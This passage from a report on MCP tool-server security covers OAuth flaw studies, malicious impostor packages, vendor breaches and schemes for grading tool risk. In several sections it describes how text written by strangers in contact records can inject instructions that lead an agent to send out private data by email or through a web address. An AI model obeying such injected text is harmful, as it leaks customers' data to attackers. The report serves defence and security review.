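The researchers then tried to test the OAuth logins from end to end, which was practical only on servers that let a client register itself automatically. 1,118 servers advertised this feature. After the researchers removed duplicates, servers that didn't work, 316 with strict company access controls and some others, 119 remained. They confirmed at least one flaw by hand in each of these.

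The most common flaw, on 114 servers, was accepting any return address from a client that registered itself. Sending login codes only to registered addresses gives little protection if an attacker can register one. If the customer-records server had this flaw, an attacker could register a program and send the salesperson a link to the vendor's real login page. If she approved the request, the attacker would receive the code for her account. On 72 of the 119 servers, the consent page didn't show where the code would go. 81 servers did not require a secure form of PKCE, a one-time proof that the program collecting the token is the one that started the login.

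The 100% figure covers only servers that let strangers register a client. These were the most likely to have registration flaws, and the sample excludes servers with strict company controls. The figure also depends on what counts as a flaw. MCP's guidance on return addresses is only a recommendation, which the researchers want made binding, so a server can have the most common flaw and still comply with the standard. But the flaw can be serious. The researchers obtained nine entries in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and seven of them concern open registration.

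For ethical reasons, the researchers used their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone else's. They confirmed that the servers accepted the dangerous requests, but tried complete attacks only in controlled environments.

### Testing the tools themselves

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, went further and sent test inputs to the tools. He searched eleven sources, including MCP directories, package libraries and internet search engines, and ran four scans between 15 and 24 July 2026. The scans confirmed 640 servers, and he tested 414 of them.

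He filed 68 security advisories, 19 of them public when he wrote the paper. One concerns a document-search server that pasted its users' search text into a database query, the same mistake a reviewer would look for in `search_contacts`. A search containing database code produced a much larger response than a normal search. The maintainer has since fixed the flaw.

Padilla found that 380 of the 414 servers (92%) lacked OAuth. At one point he calls this a rate of "unauthenticated servers", which is wrong because a server without OAuth can still require a fixed key. In the one scan for which he reports the number, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone call their tools without a credential. The 92% is also partly a result of how he chose the servers. He excluded those that answered with an authentication error and writes that he tested only servers "with no authentication requirement", so a well-protected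 server had little chance of being among the 414.

He also counted 687 tools that appeared to let callers run system commands without a login. He identified them largely by their names and descriptions, so some may be less powerful than they look.

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (42%) were missing from the scan three days later. Some may only have been offline for a while, but a customer who approves a server like this may soon find that it is unavailable or has moved to a new address that nobody has reviewed.

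Padilla's method is more intrusive than Zhou and colleagues' because he sent attack-like inputs to other people's live servers and notified the maintainers afterwards. He ran no tests designed to overload a server, kept no data, and normally gave maintainers 90 days before publishing. This restraint limits the evidence, because when he tested whether one server could reach an internal address that provides cloud credentials, he measured the delay (11.9 seconds instead of 0.3) but didn't retrieve the response. The delay suggests that the server reached the address, but it could have another cause. Padilla worked alone and hasn't yet measured how often his tests raise false alarms, so his counts for each type of flaw are rough.

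### Why the two studies disagree

| Measure | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Tools open to anyone | 3,233 of 7,973 (41%) | 106 of 464 (23%) |
| No OAuth, including servers with fixed keys | 5,545 of 7,973 (70%) | 380 of 414 (92%) |
| At least one flaw in the OAuth login | 119 of 119 tested | Not reported |

Zhou and colleagues found more open servers than Padilla but fewer without OAuth, so neither sample is less secure on both measures. The search engines they used find any machine that responds, including forgotten experiments. Padilla also searched directories and package libraries, where developers publish servers intended for use. The studies may also define "open" differently. Padilla counted servers that let anyone call a tool, which excludes a server that shows everyone its tool list but requires a key for each call.

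Neither study covers servers inside company networks or compares vendors that have a SOC 2 report or a directory listing with vendors that don't. The sales company therefore can't tell from these rates how likely its own vendor is to have a flaw. But the rates are a good reason to test the login. Calling the server without a token takes a minute, and even by the lower figure, almost a quarter of the servers would have failed that test.

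### Packages that impersonate a vendor

Neither study looked for victims, but some incidents had them. Postmark sends email for other companies' software. In September 2025, a developer copied the code of its official MCP server and published it as `postmark-mcp` on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. The first 15 versions worked normally, but version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's address.

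The security company Koi, which discovered the change, calls this the first real malicious MCP server. Based on 1,500 downloads a week, Koi guesses that 300 organisations used the package and that it leaked 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. But The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and that it had 1,643 downloads in total, so it had little time to become the trusted everyday tool that Koi describes. Koi also sells software that blocks such packages.

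Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its server on npm. A customer who followed the links in Postmark's own documentation, as in the first of the eleven checks, would not have installed the impostor. A SOC 2 report on Postmark would not have helped, because the package belonged to somebody else. Pinning the tool descriptions would not have caught the change either, since Koi found that only the code had changed. Locking the package to a reviewed version would have kept the extra line out. The developer deleted the package from npm, but that didn't affect installed copies, so customers who already had version 1.0.16 needed to remove it themselves.

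OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes an npm package from June 2026 called `mcp-server-postgres`, which posed as the official MCP server for the Postgres database. The package ran a program as soon as someone installed it and sent out information that included the computer's name. A reviewer who installed it to read its tool descriptions would have already run that program.

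### Asana's mix-up between customers

Asana, which sells project management software, opened its MCP server to customers on 1 May 2025. A bug, apparently there from the start, could expose one company's projects and tasks to users at another. Asana discovered it on 4 June and took the server offline the same day, according to UpGuard (2025), which quotes the notice to customers. Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, according to Nudge Security. The exposed data may have included comments and uploaded files, but there was no sign that an attacker had used the bug or that anyone had looked at another company's data.

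Of the suppliers in these incidents, Asana has the best-documented record of audits, but the bug still reached its customers. Asana's *Security, Privacy, and Infrastructure* already listed SOC 2 Type II audits in April 2024. In its contract terms, *Data Security Standards*, the company promises a yearly audit, a yearly outside penetration test, and review and testing of all code changes that affect customer data.

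It is unclear whether an auditor had examined the MCP server. Asana's *MCP Server* described it as an experimental beta, provided "as is". The server was five weeks old when Asana found the bug, so even an audit report that covered it would have contained little evidence about it. We can therefore infer little from the incident about the quality of Asana's audits.

A reviewer with two trial accounts might have found the bug, depending on what triggered it. Asana promised customers a detailed explanation on request. A simpler precaution would have been to connect the beta only to invented or unimportant projects until it had been in use for a while.

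Asana also took 12 days to tell customers about the bug after discovering it. Its status updates, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana*, first described the outage as "maintenance" and did not mention a bug until 16 June, the day Asana notified customers. A contract with a reporting deadline of, say, three days could have shortened the wait. Asana did offer logs to help customers work out what others might have seen, which is a practical reason to ask about logs before approving a server.

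### A weakness at the hosting company

Smithery runs a catalogue of MCP servers and hosts many of them for their developers. In June 2025 the security company GitGuardian found that anyone who submitted a server could obtain files from the machine that prepared it for hosting. One file contained a key with far broader permissions than necessary, which gave control of more than 3,000 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers.

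An attacker with the key could have run code on any of these servers and collected the login details customers sent to them. GitGuardian demonstrated this by capturing an API key in the traffic to one server. Smithery replaced its own key the day after GitGuardian reported the problem and completed the fix a day later. GitGuardian published its account in October and said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

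A customer could not have found this weakness by testing a server, because it was in the underlying hosting. Asking who hosted the server would at least have revealed that it depended on Smithery. According to GitGuardian, most MCP servers use fixed, long-lived keys to reach other services, which a thief can use until someone cancels them. Short-lived tokens with narrow permissions would have limited the damage.

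It isn't clear whether Smithery had been audited. An auditor who examined its access controls might have questioned why a key on a build machine could control live servers. But a SOC 2 report on a developer who used Smithery would probably have excluded the hosting, so the developer's auditor wouldn't have asked about the key.

### A flaw on the customer's side

The flaw in the linking program mcp-remote put the customer's own computers at risk. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) rates its severity at 9.6 out of 10. JFrog showed that a malicious server could run any command on a Windows computer. On macOS and Linux, the server could start programs but had less control over them. JFrog demonstrated the attack but reported no victims.

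Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 have the flaw, and version 0.1.16 fixes it. Users were at risk if they connected to a malicious server, or to a legitimate one over an unencrypted connection that an attacker on the same network could alter. The sales company could have protected itself by updating the program and allowing only encrypted connections to approved addresses.

Many people had good reason to trust mcp-remote. Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, and other well-known companies mentioned it in their official instructions and guides. These mentions show that the program is useful, but not that anyone has checked its security. A SOC 2 report on the customer-records vendor wouldn't cover mcp-remote either, since the program runs on the salesperson's laptop.

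### The theft of Drift's tokens

The largest of these incidents involved Drift, an AI chat program for company websites, rather than an MCP server. Customers linked Drift to their Salesforce accounts and other services, so its owner, the sales software company Salesloft, held tokens for those accounts, just as the customer-records server would hold tokens for a separate mail company.

Intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account at times between March and June 2025, according to the company's statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They then entered Drift's cloud systems and took customers' OAuth tokens, which they used from 8 August until at least 18 August to copy data from the customers' Salesforce accounts. A Google analyst knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data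 Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*.

Salesloft's first warning, on 20 August, asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not say that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google described the theft six days later. On 28 August, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) added in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that other services were also affected, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as possibly stolen.

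The attackers did not need a flaw in Salesforce. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that customers probably saw Drift as an ordinary approved Salesforce app, even though their data's safety also depended on Salesloft's cloud. A reviewer who asks where a vendor stores its tokens will see this dependence before approving the connection.

Narrow, short-lived tokens would have limited the damage here too. Tying the tokens to a secret key would have helped only if Salesloft had kept the key somewhere the intruders couldn't reach. Customers with their own logs and a quick way to cancel Drift's access could also have limited the loss if they had noticed the unusual downloads.

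It is unclear whether Salesloft had a SOC 2 report at the time. Such a report would be relevant because it covers controls on access to code and cloud systems and monitoring for intruders. CyberScoop reported in September that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account or why the tokens were in that cloud environment. Without this information, nobody outside the company can say which control failed.

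### The incidents and the checks

| Incident | What failed | Extent | Audit of the supplier | Checks most likely to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `postmark-mcp` | An impostor added a line that copied emails | 1,643 downloads, number of victims unknown | None known | Confirm the operator, lock the package version |
| `mcp-server-postgres` | An impostor's package ran harmful code on installation | Unknown | None known | Confirm the operator before installing |
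| Asana | The server mixed up customers' data | About 1,000 customers, no known misuse | SOC 2 Type II, but unclear whether it covered the server | Test isolation, keep real data out of a beta |
| Smithery | One key controlled too many servers | More than 3,000 applications at risk, no known misuse | Unclear | Ask who hosts the server, use short-lived tokens |
| mcp-remote | The client ran commands from a malicious server | Users of the affected versions, no known victims | None known | Record and update client versions |
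| Drift | Intruders stole stored tokens | More than 700 organisations possibly affected | Unclear | Narrow permissions, ask about token storage, cancel access quickly |

Reading the tool descriptions would not have prevented any of these incidents, although most lists of MCP threats prominently include instructions hidden in those descriptions. Such hidden instructions may be rare, or just hard to notice. The sales company should still read the descriptions, but the incidents suggest focusing more of the review on who runs the server and what happens to its tokens.

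The last column of the table also relies on hindsight. An isolation test is easy to recommend after reading about the Asana bug, but a reviewer in May 2025 would have had to choose among many possible tests without knowing where the bug was.

### Why no rate of harm follows

These six cases are not a random sample. Security companies discovered several and had a commercial reason to publicise them. Asana had customers to notify, whereas a volunteer whose server leaks data may never find out.

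There is also no count of the servers that had no incident. Suppose five of ten collected incidents involved suppliers with a SOC 2 report. If half of all suppliers have a report, the two groups have incidents at the same rate, but if only one in twenty does, suppliers with a report have incidents at 19 times the rate of the others. Even then, the reports might not be the cause. Audited suppliers tend to be larger and hold more data, which makes them more attractive to attackers and probably more likely to detect and disclose a breach.

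A fair comparison would apply the same tests to reviewed and unreviewed servers with similar tools, data and numbers of users. Padilla has released his testing software for free, so a researcher could run it, with the vendors' permission, on servers from a strict directory and on similar unlisted ones. That would show whether the reviewed servers have fewer flaws. To learn whether they also cause less harm, someone would have to follow both groups for years and persuade the vendors to report every incident.

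## How risk-level labels are assigned

A label such as "high risk" is a judgement, not a measured probability, because nobody knows how often tool servers cause harm. People use the term for four different judgements.

| Label | Who assigns it | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The vendor | What a tool does | `search_contacts` only reads data |
| Depth of review | A directory operator | How closely someone looked at the server | "Community" |
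| Score | A scanner | Suspected flaws in the code or descriptions | Grade B |
| Grade for a use | The customer | How much harm the server could do in this deployment | High for the sales team |

These labels can differ without any of them being wrong. The customer-records server could have an accurate read-only declaration, a directory's checkmark and a scanner's top grade, and still be a high risk for a company whose staff note customers' illnesses in the comments field. Only the company's own grade reflects what is in the records and which other tools the agent has.

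### The vendor's declaration

MCP added tool annotations in March 2025. They let a vendor give each tool a display title and four true-or-false "hints", whose definitions and defaults are listed in the protocol's schema (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The three right-hand columns show what an honest vendor might declare.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | `search_contacts` | `update_contact` | `send_email` |
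|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change anything | False | True | False | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy data, not just add to it | True | n/a | True | False |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same input has no further effect | False | n/a | True | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | True | False | False | True |

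The destructive and idempotent hints apply only to tools that change something. If the vendor leaves out a hint, the riskiest value applies by default, so a tool with no annotations counts as one that changes data, may destroy it, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. In March 2026, however, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers wrote that many servers had no annotations and that hosts varied in how strictly they applied the defaults.

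Even honest annotations can mislead. `send_email` adds a message and deletes nothing, so the vendor can fairly mark it as non-destructive, although nobody can unsend the email. A host that asks for confirmation only before destructive actions would send it without asking. `search_contacts` reads only the vendor's own database, so the vendor can defend setting its open-world annotation to "false", even though strangers wrote some of the text in that database.

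A dishonest vendor can lie in its annotations, for example by marking a tool that deletes files as read-only. During the design discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, co-creator of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), asked how a client would use a flag it couldn't trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each host decide how much weight to give it. The July 2026 MCP specification requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Hosts still have to decide which servers to trust, and according to the maintainers, most trust whatever the user has installed.

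### From a hint to a confirmation

Hosts mainly use annotations to decide whether to ask the user before a call. Suppose the sales company's host trusts the vendor. When the model calls `search_contacts`, the host runs it immediately because the tool is marked read-only. When the model calls `update_contact`, the host shows the salesperson the old and new phone numbers and waits for her approval. If the connection then fails, the host can safely repeat the update because the tool is idempotent. It should not repeat `send_email`, or the bakery might get the same message twice. If the host doesn't trust the vendor, it should ask about all three tools or use the company's own classification.

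Anthropic lets read-only tools run without confirmation for each call, but destructive tools can require it. Whether a call needs confirmation can also depend on user, organisation and conversation settings. At OpenAI's low-risk level, ChatGPT approves low-risk actions automatically and may ask about riskier ones or refuse them. For some individual apps, an administrator can choose "Allow all actions", which removes the additional prompts.

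Before choosing the low-risk level, the sales company should check how ChatGPT classifies its tools. A reviewer can ask ChatGPT to change a made-up contact and to send an email to the reviewer's own address, then see which request needs approval.

Annotations don't enforce anything or make a model resist injected instructions. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox to guarantee that data cannot leave.

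Developers have proposed several more annotations, including one for tools whose output may be unsafe. A Model Context Protocol interest group is reviewing six such proposals and considering whether tool results should have annotations too. If results had annotations, the `search_contacts` server could mark a contact's comments as text written by strangers, and the host could then require approval for every email in the rest of the conversation.

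### OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels

A host's maker can also label its own features. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a standard warning label for a few network-related features in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and the coding agent Codex. The label marks features whose risks the industry's defences don't yet fully address. For example, a developer giving Codex internet access sees the label on the settings screen, with an explanation of what will change, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate.

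OpenAI will remove the label from a feature once better safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk for general use. The label therefore describes the state of OpenAI's defences, not the quality of any tool server. If the customer-records server appears in ChatGPT without the label, the sales company can't conclude anything about the server from that. The label is not a score, and the announcement gives no threshold for it.

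OpenAI announced the labels with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that blocks or limits features an attacker could use to steal data. In this mode, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages, so it makes no live request that could carry data to an attacker. Company administrators can choose which apps, and which actions within them, remain available. For example, they might let a sales director with sensitive accounts use `search_contacts` but not `send_email`.

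Willison approves of Lockdown Mode because its restrictions don't rely on an AI model that an attacker could fool. He says its existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect robustly against a determined data thief. Unlike the warning label, which leaves the decision to the user, Lockdown Mode works even if the user never reads a warning.

### CVSS grades a flaw

Security teams usually grade software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. A score of 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 9.0 or more is critical. The flaw in mcp-remote scored 9.6, which made it critical.

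A CVSS score rates a vulnerability, not a server. For example, a flaw in mcp-remote kept its score of 9.6, although anyone who updated the software no longer had the flaw. A server with no known vulnerabilities has no CVSS score, but perhaps nobody has looked for any. CVSS also doesn't measure the danger of a tool that works as intended, such as `send_email`.

### OWASP's score for flaws in agents

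OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adjusts a CVSS score for what the agent can do. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). Parts of it are provisional, and OWASP is asking organisations to apply it and report their results.

The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten characteristics, such as acting without approval, and adds them up. The calculation is then:

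uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of characteristics ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working example exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

Suppose search text can alter the database query behind `search_contacts`, a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0. The sales company's assistant might get 1 for acting without approval and 1 for taking instructions in ordinary language. It might get 0.5 each for its tools, use of context, unpredictability, opacity and memory, and 0 for changing identity, working with other agents and modifying itself. The sum is 4.5, so the uplift is 2 × 0.45 × 0.97 ≈ 0.87. With no safeguards, the flaw scores 8.9, which is high. If the assistant also kept long-term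 memories, the sum would be 5 and the flaw would score 9.0, which is critical.

The adjustment for safeguards has a much larger effect. If the company required approval for every action, the first characteristic would fall to 0 and the score would fall from 8.9 to 8.7. If the assessor judged the safeguards "strong", the score would fall from 8.9 to 5.9. No flaw with strong safeguards can score above 6.7, so an assessor who is too generous about safeguards can put even the worst flaw in the medium band. OWASP requires "strong" safeguards to be ones that someone has validated and can consistently enforce.

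AIVSS is most useful when it shows that the agent is the main source of risk. OWASP gives the example of a flaw that scores 2.1 in CVSS but 7.1 in AIVSS. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent's tools or autonomy, because repairing the flaw alone would barely reduce the risk.

### A score for a whole server

Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, propose a score for a server's entire code. They applied it to 222 open-source servers written in Python, each with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub. The method has four steps:

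1. Scanners search the code for possible weaknesses. The researchers used two on every server and a third on some of them.
2. Each finding gets a type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of programming mistakes. A second catalogue, CAPEC, links the type to known methods of attack.
3. Each type gets a score, which is its likelihood multiplied by its impact. Both come from ratings in the catalogues.
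4. The scores and the number of findings are combined into one score per server.

Path traversal, in which a caller tricks a program into opening files outside the permitted folder, illustrates the third step. Its likelihood is 9, the product of the likelihood of attack (3), the likelihood of exploitation (3) and the number of stages at which developers can introduce the mistake (1). Its impact is 15, the typical severity (5) times the number of listed consequences (3). Multiplying likelihood by impact gives 135, which corresponds to 33.3 on the framework's scale, where the worst type scores 100.

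For a server with *N* findings, in which a type with score *w* occurs *f* times, the fourth step is

server score = √(Σ *f w*² ÷ *N*) × log₁₀(*N* + 1)

Squaring the scores gives severe weaknesses more weight, and the logarithm limits how much a long list of findings raises the total. Suppose the customer-records server has four cases of missing authorization (33.3 each) and one search field that can alter a database query (83.3). The square root of the mean squared score is about 48, compared with a plain average of 43, and the server's score is about 37. With twenty times as many findings in the same proportions, the server's score would be about 96, or 2.6 times as high.

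Finally, the researchers took the logarithm of every server's score and rescaled the results so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 100. They divided this range into five equal bands. The scanners reported 15,962 findings, and 191 of the 222 servers had at least one.

| Band | Share of the 191 servers |
|---|---|
| Very low | 0.5% |
| Low | 9.9% |
| Medium | 23.6% |
| High | 47.6% |
| Very high | 18.3% |

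"High" means high risk compared with the other servers in the sample. If every server's score before rescaling fell by 90%, the bands would stay the same. The very low band contains a single server, and the method always puts at least one there, however risky the servers are.

The scores for the types are also a poor guide to some of the dangers in MCP. Missing authentication, which can leave a server open to anyone, gets only 25. The type that covers confused deputies gets 5, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate the risk. The likelihood of exploitation was also unrated for 76% of the CWE entries, so the researchers borrowed ratings from related entries where they could. A reviewer can use the method to choose which servers to examine first, but not to decide whether a server is safe enough.

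### Grading the customer-records server

The sales company can grade each tool on the harm it could do in its own deployment. Suppose it uses three factors, each from 1 to 5:

- data sensitivity, from public information (1) to data that could seriously harm people if it leaked (5)
- irreversibility, from no change at all (1) to a change that nobody can undo (5)
- exposure to outside text, from none (1) to text that anyone can write (5)

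An average below 2.5 is low risk, 2.5 to 3.9 is medium, and 4 or more is high. The company could also apply these bands to the highest of the three numbers.

| Tool | Sensitivity | Irreversibility | Outside text | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_contacts` | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.7 (medium) | 5 (high) |
| `update_contact` | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.0 (low) | 3 (medium) |
| `send_email` | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2.7 (medium) | 5 (high) |

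The mean works well when the numbers estimate the same thing. If three reviewers rate the irreversibility of `update_contact` as 2, 3 and 4, averaging them reduces the effect of one reviewer's mistake. The mean is misleading when the numbers measure different dangers, because a low rating on one factor offsets a high rating on another. A tool that reads customers' passport numbers, with ratings of 5, 1 and 1, would average 2.3 and count as low-risk. OWASP also warns against averaging its own scores, because equal steps on the scale don't represent equal amounts of harm.

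The maximum is right when one factor alone can cause serious harm. This is clearly true of the passport numbers and of an email that can't be unsent. For `search_contacts`, the right grade depends on the agent's other tools. If the agent can only search and answer, a stranger's comment can make the answer misleading but can't make the agent send or change anything, so medium is fair. If the agent can also act, the comment may determine what it does, so high is better.

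The company rarely knows which tools its staff will add next month, so it should normally use the maximum. But every tool that reads email or web pages then gets a high-risk grade. If nearly all tools have the same grade, it no longer helps to decide which ones need attention.

### Why the pair deserves a higher grade

Neither the mean nor the maximum reveals a dangerous combination of tools. `search_contacts` and `send_email` each have a mean of 2.7 and a maximum of 5, so the pair has the same mean and maximum as either tool alone. The company therefore needs a separate test for the three abilities of the "lethal trifecta".

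| | Reads private data | Reads untrusted text | Can send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_contacts` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `send_email` | No | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent needs both tools to read a stranger's request for the customer list and carry it out. A simple rule is to raise the grade by one level, here from high to very high, whenever an agent has all three abilities.

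The company should apply the test to all the tools an agent can use in one conversation, including those built into the host. An agent that has no `send_email` tool but can open any web address can still send out a customer's phone number by putting it in the address.

The host could also apply the test during the conversation. Model Context Protocol's maintainers quote a reader of Willison's newsletter who suggests treating a session as tainted once the agent has read untrusted text. The host would then block any action that could send data out, or require a person to approve it. The salesperson could dictate an email to a known address without interruption, but would have to approve one that the agent wrote after searching the records. Most emails would still need approval, because the agent will usually look up the address first.

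Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three abilities to restrict without making the system much less useful. The sales company could let the agent write drafts that a salesperson sends from her own mail program. It could also remove the comments from search results, but this would only reduce the agent's exposure to text from strangers, who may also have typed the names and company names.

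### Consequences, owners and expiry dates

A grade is useful only if it changes what the agent may do. The sales company might adopt the following rules. The more restrictive grades would also keep the confirmation requirement for tools that send or change something.

| Grade | Consequence | Example | Owner | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The agent uses the tool automatically | Searching invented contacts in a trial account | Team leader | 12 months |
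| Medium | A person confirms each call | `update_contact` | Sales manager | 6 months |
| High | Restricted scopes and a limited group of users | `search_contacts` on real records, read-only and only for the salesperson's own customers | Person responsible for customer data | 3 months |
| Very high | Refusal until the company changes the setup | `search_contacts` and `send_email` together without restrictions | Head of security | 6 months, or when the setup changes |

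The owner of a grade is a named person who can withdraw the tool's approval and has to renew it. For a high-risk tool, the owner should be someone responsible for the data, not for sales targets, because a sales manager benefits from the tool's convenience and may not suffer the consequences of a leak. If the owner leaves the company, someone should take over the grade the same day.

When an approval expires, the host should block the tool until the owner renews the approval, because there is little reason to renew if the tool keeps working. A refusal should also have a review date, because the vendor may have fixed the problem, and staff who still need the tool may look for a way around the ban.

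The grade applies to a particular use. The company can refuse the unrestricted pair, approve drafts instead of direct sending, and grade that arrangement as high risk. It should record the change that lowered the grade, so an administrator who later turns direct sending back on knows the approval no longer applies.

### Should a SOC 2 report lower the grade?

The argument for lowering a server's risk level is that risk depends on how likely harm is as well as how severe it would be. If an auditor has found that the vendor removes former employees' access and reviews changes to its code, a leak at the vendor is probably less likely. A company that ignores this evidence rates careful and careless vendors the same, which gives neither a reason to improve.

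The three factors in the sales company's grade describe the tool and its use. A SOC 2 report doesn't make the contacts less sensitive, an email easier to recall or a stranger's comment less likely to influence a model. If the report lowered the overall grade from high to medium, the company might relax its limits on who can use the tool because of evidence unrelated to those limits.

It is better to keep separate entries for the harm the tool could do and for confidence in the vendor. A favourable report that covers the tool server could extend an approval from three months to six, or allow the vendor to hold more sensitive data, but it should not remove a confirmation or permit combining `search_contacts` and `send_email`. A report that covers only the web application should not extend the server's approval.

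Likewise, an AIVSS assessor who counted a SOC 2 report as a "strong" mitigation would cut every score by a third, even though the auditor may never have tested a defence against the flaw being scored.

### False confidence and ignored labels

Risk labels can look more certain than the evidence behind them. Schipper addresses this by marking each signal in his catalogue of servers as attested, reported or inferred. An attested signal has a record that anyone can verify, a reported one repeats a claim from a registry or directory, and an inferred one is a guess based on a scan. Strong evidence is rare, as only 2,122 of the 74,101 servers have a cryptographic record of how their package was built.

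The sales company could mark its own grades the same way, since "high, inferred from the tool's name" and "high, confirmed with two trial accounts" should lead to different next steps.

Labels also go out of date. In the month before Schipper's September 2026 article, the servers in his catalogue together had an average of 3,657 new releases a day, and he classed 20,417 of the grades as stale. An expiry date only limits this problem, because a server approved for three months can change on the second day.

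The opposite objection is that people ignore labels. Model Context Protocol's maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents see confirmation prompts as friction and prefer to rely on sandboxes. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode that prevents the agent from changing anything, but only about 17% of users turn it on. Many of the others probably need to write data, so they aren't necessarily careless, but the figure still suggests that a company shouldn't expect most of its staff to choose a restriction voluntarily.

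Both objections are stronger against labels that only inform. A salesperson may overlook the word "high" beside `send_email`, but she can't use a tool that the host has removed. The sales company should therefore enforce the most important limits in the host's settings and ask for confirmation only when a person can judge the decision, such as whether the bakery should receive a particular message.

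The company can also test whether confirmation catches mistakes. If staff have approved all of the last 500 emails, either the agent made no mistakes or staff are approving emails without reading them carefully. A reviewer could have the agent propose an obviously wrong but harmless email, addressed to the reviewer's own test mailbox, and count how many people refuse to send it. If most people approve it, the company should stop counting confirmation as a safeguard and restrict the tool instead.
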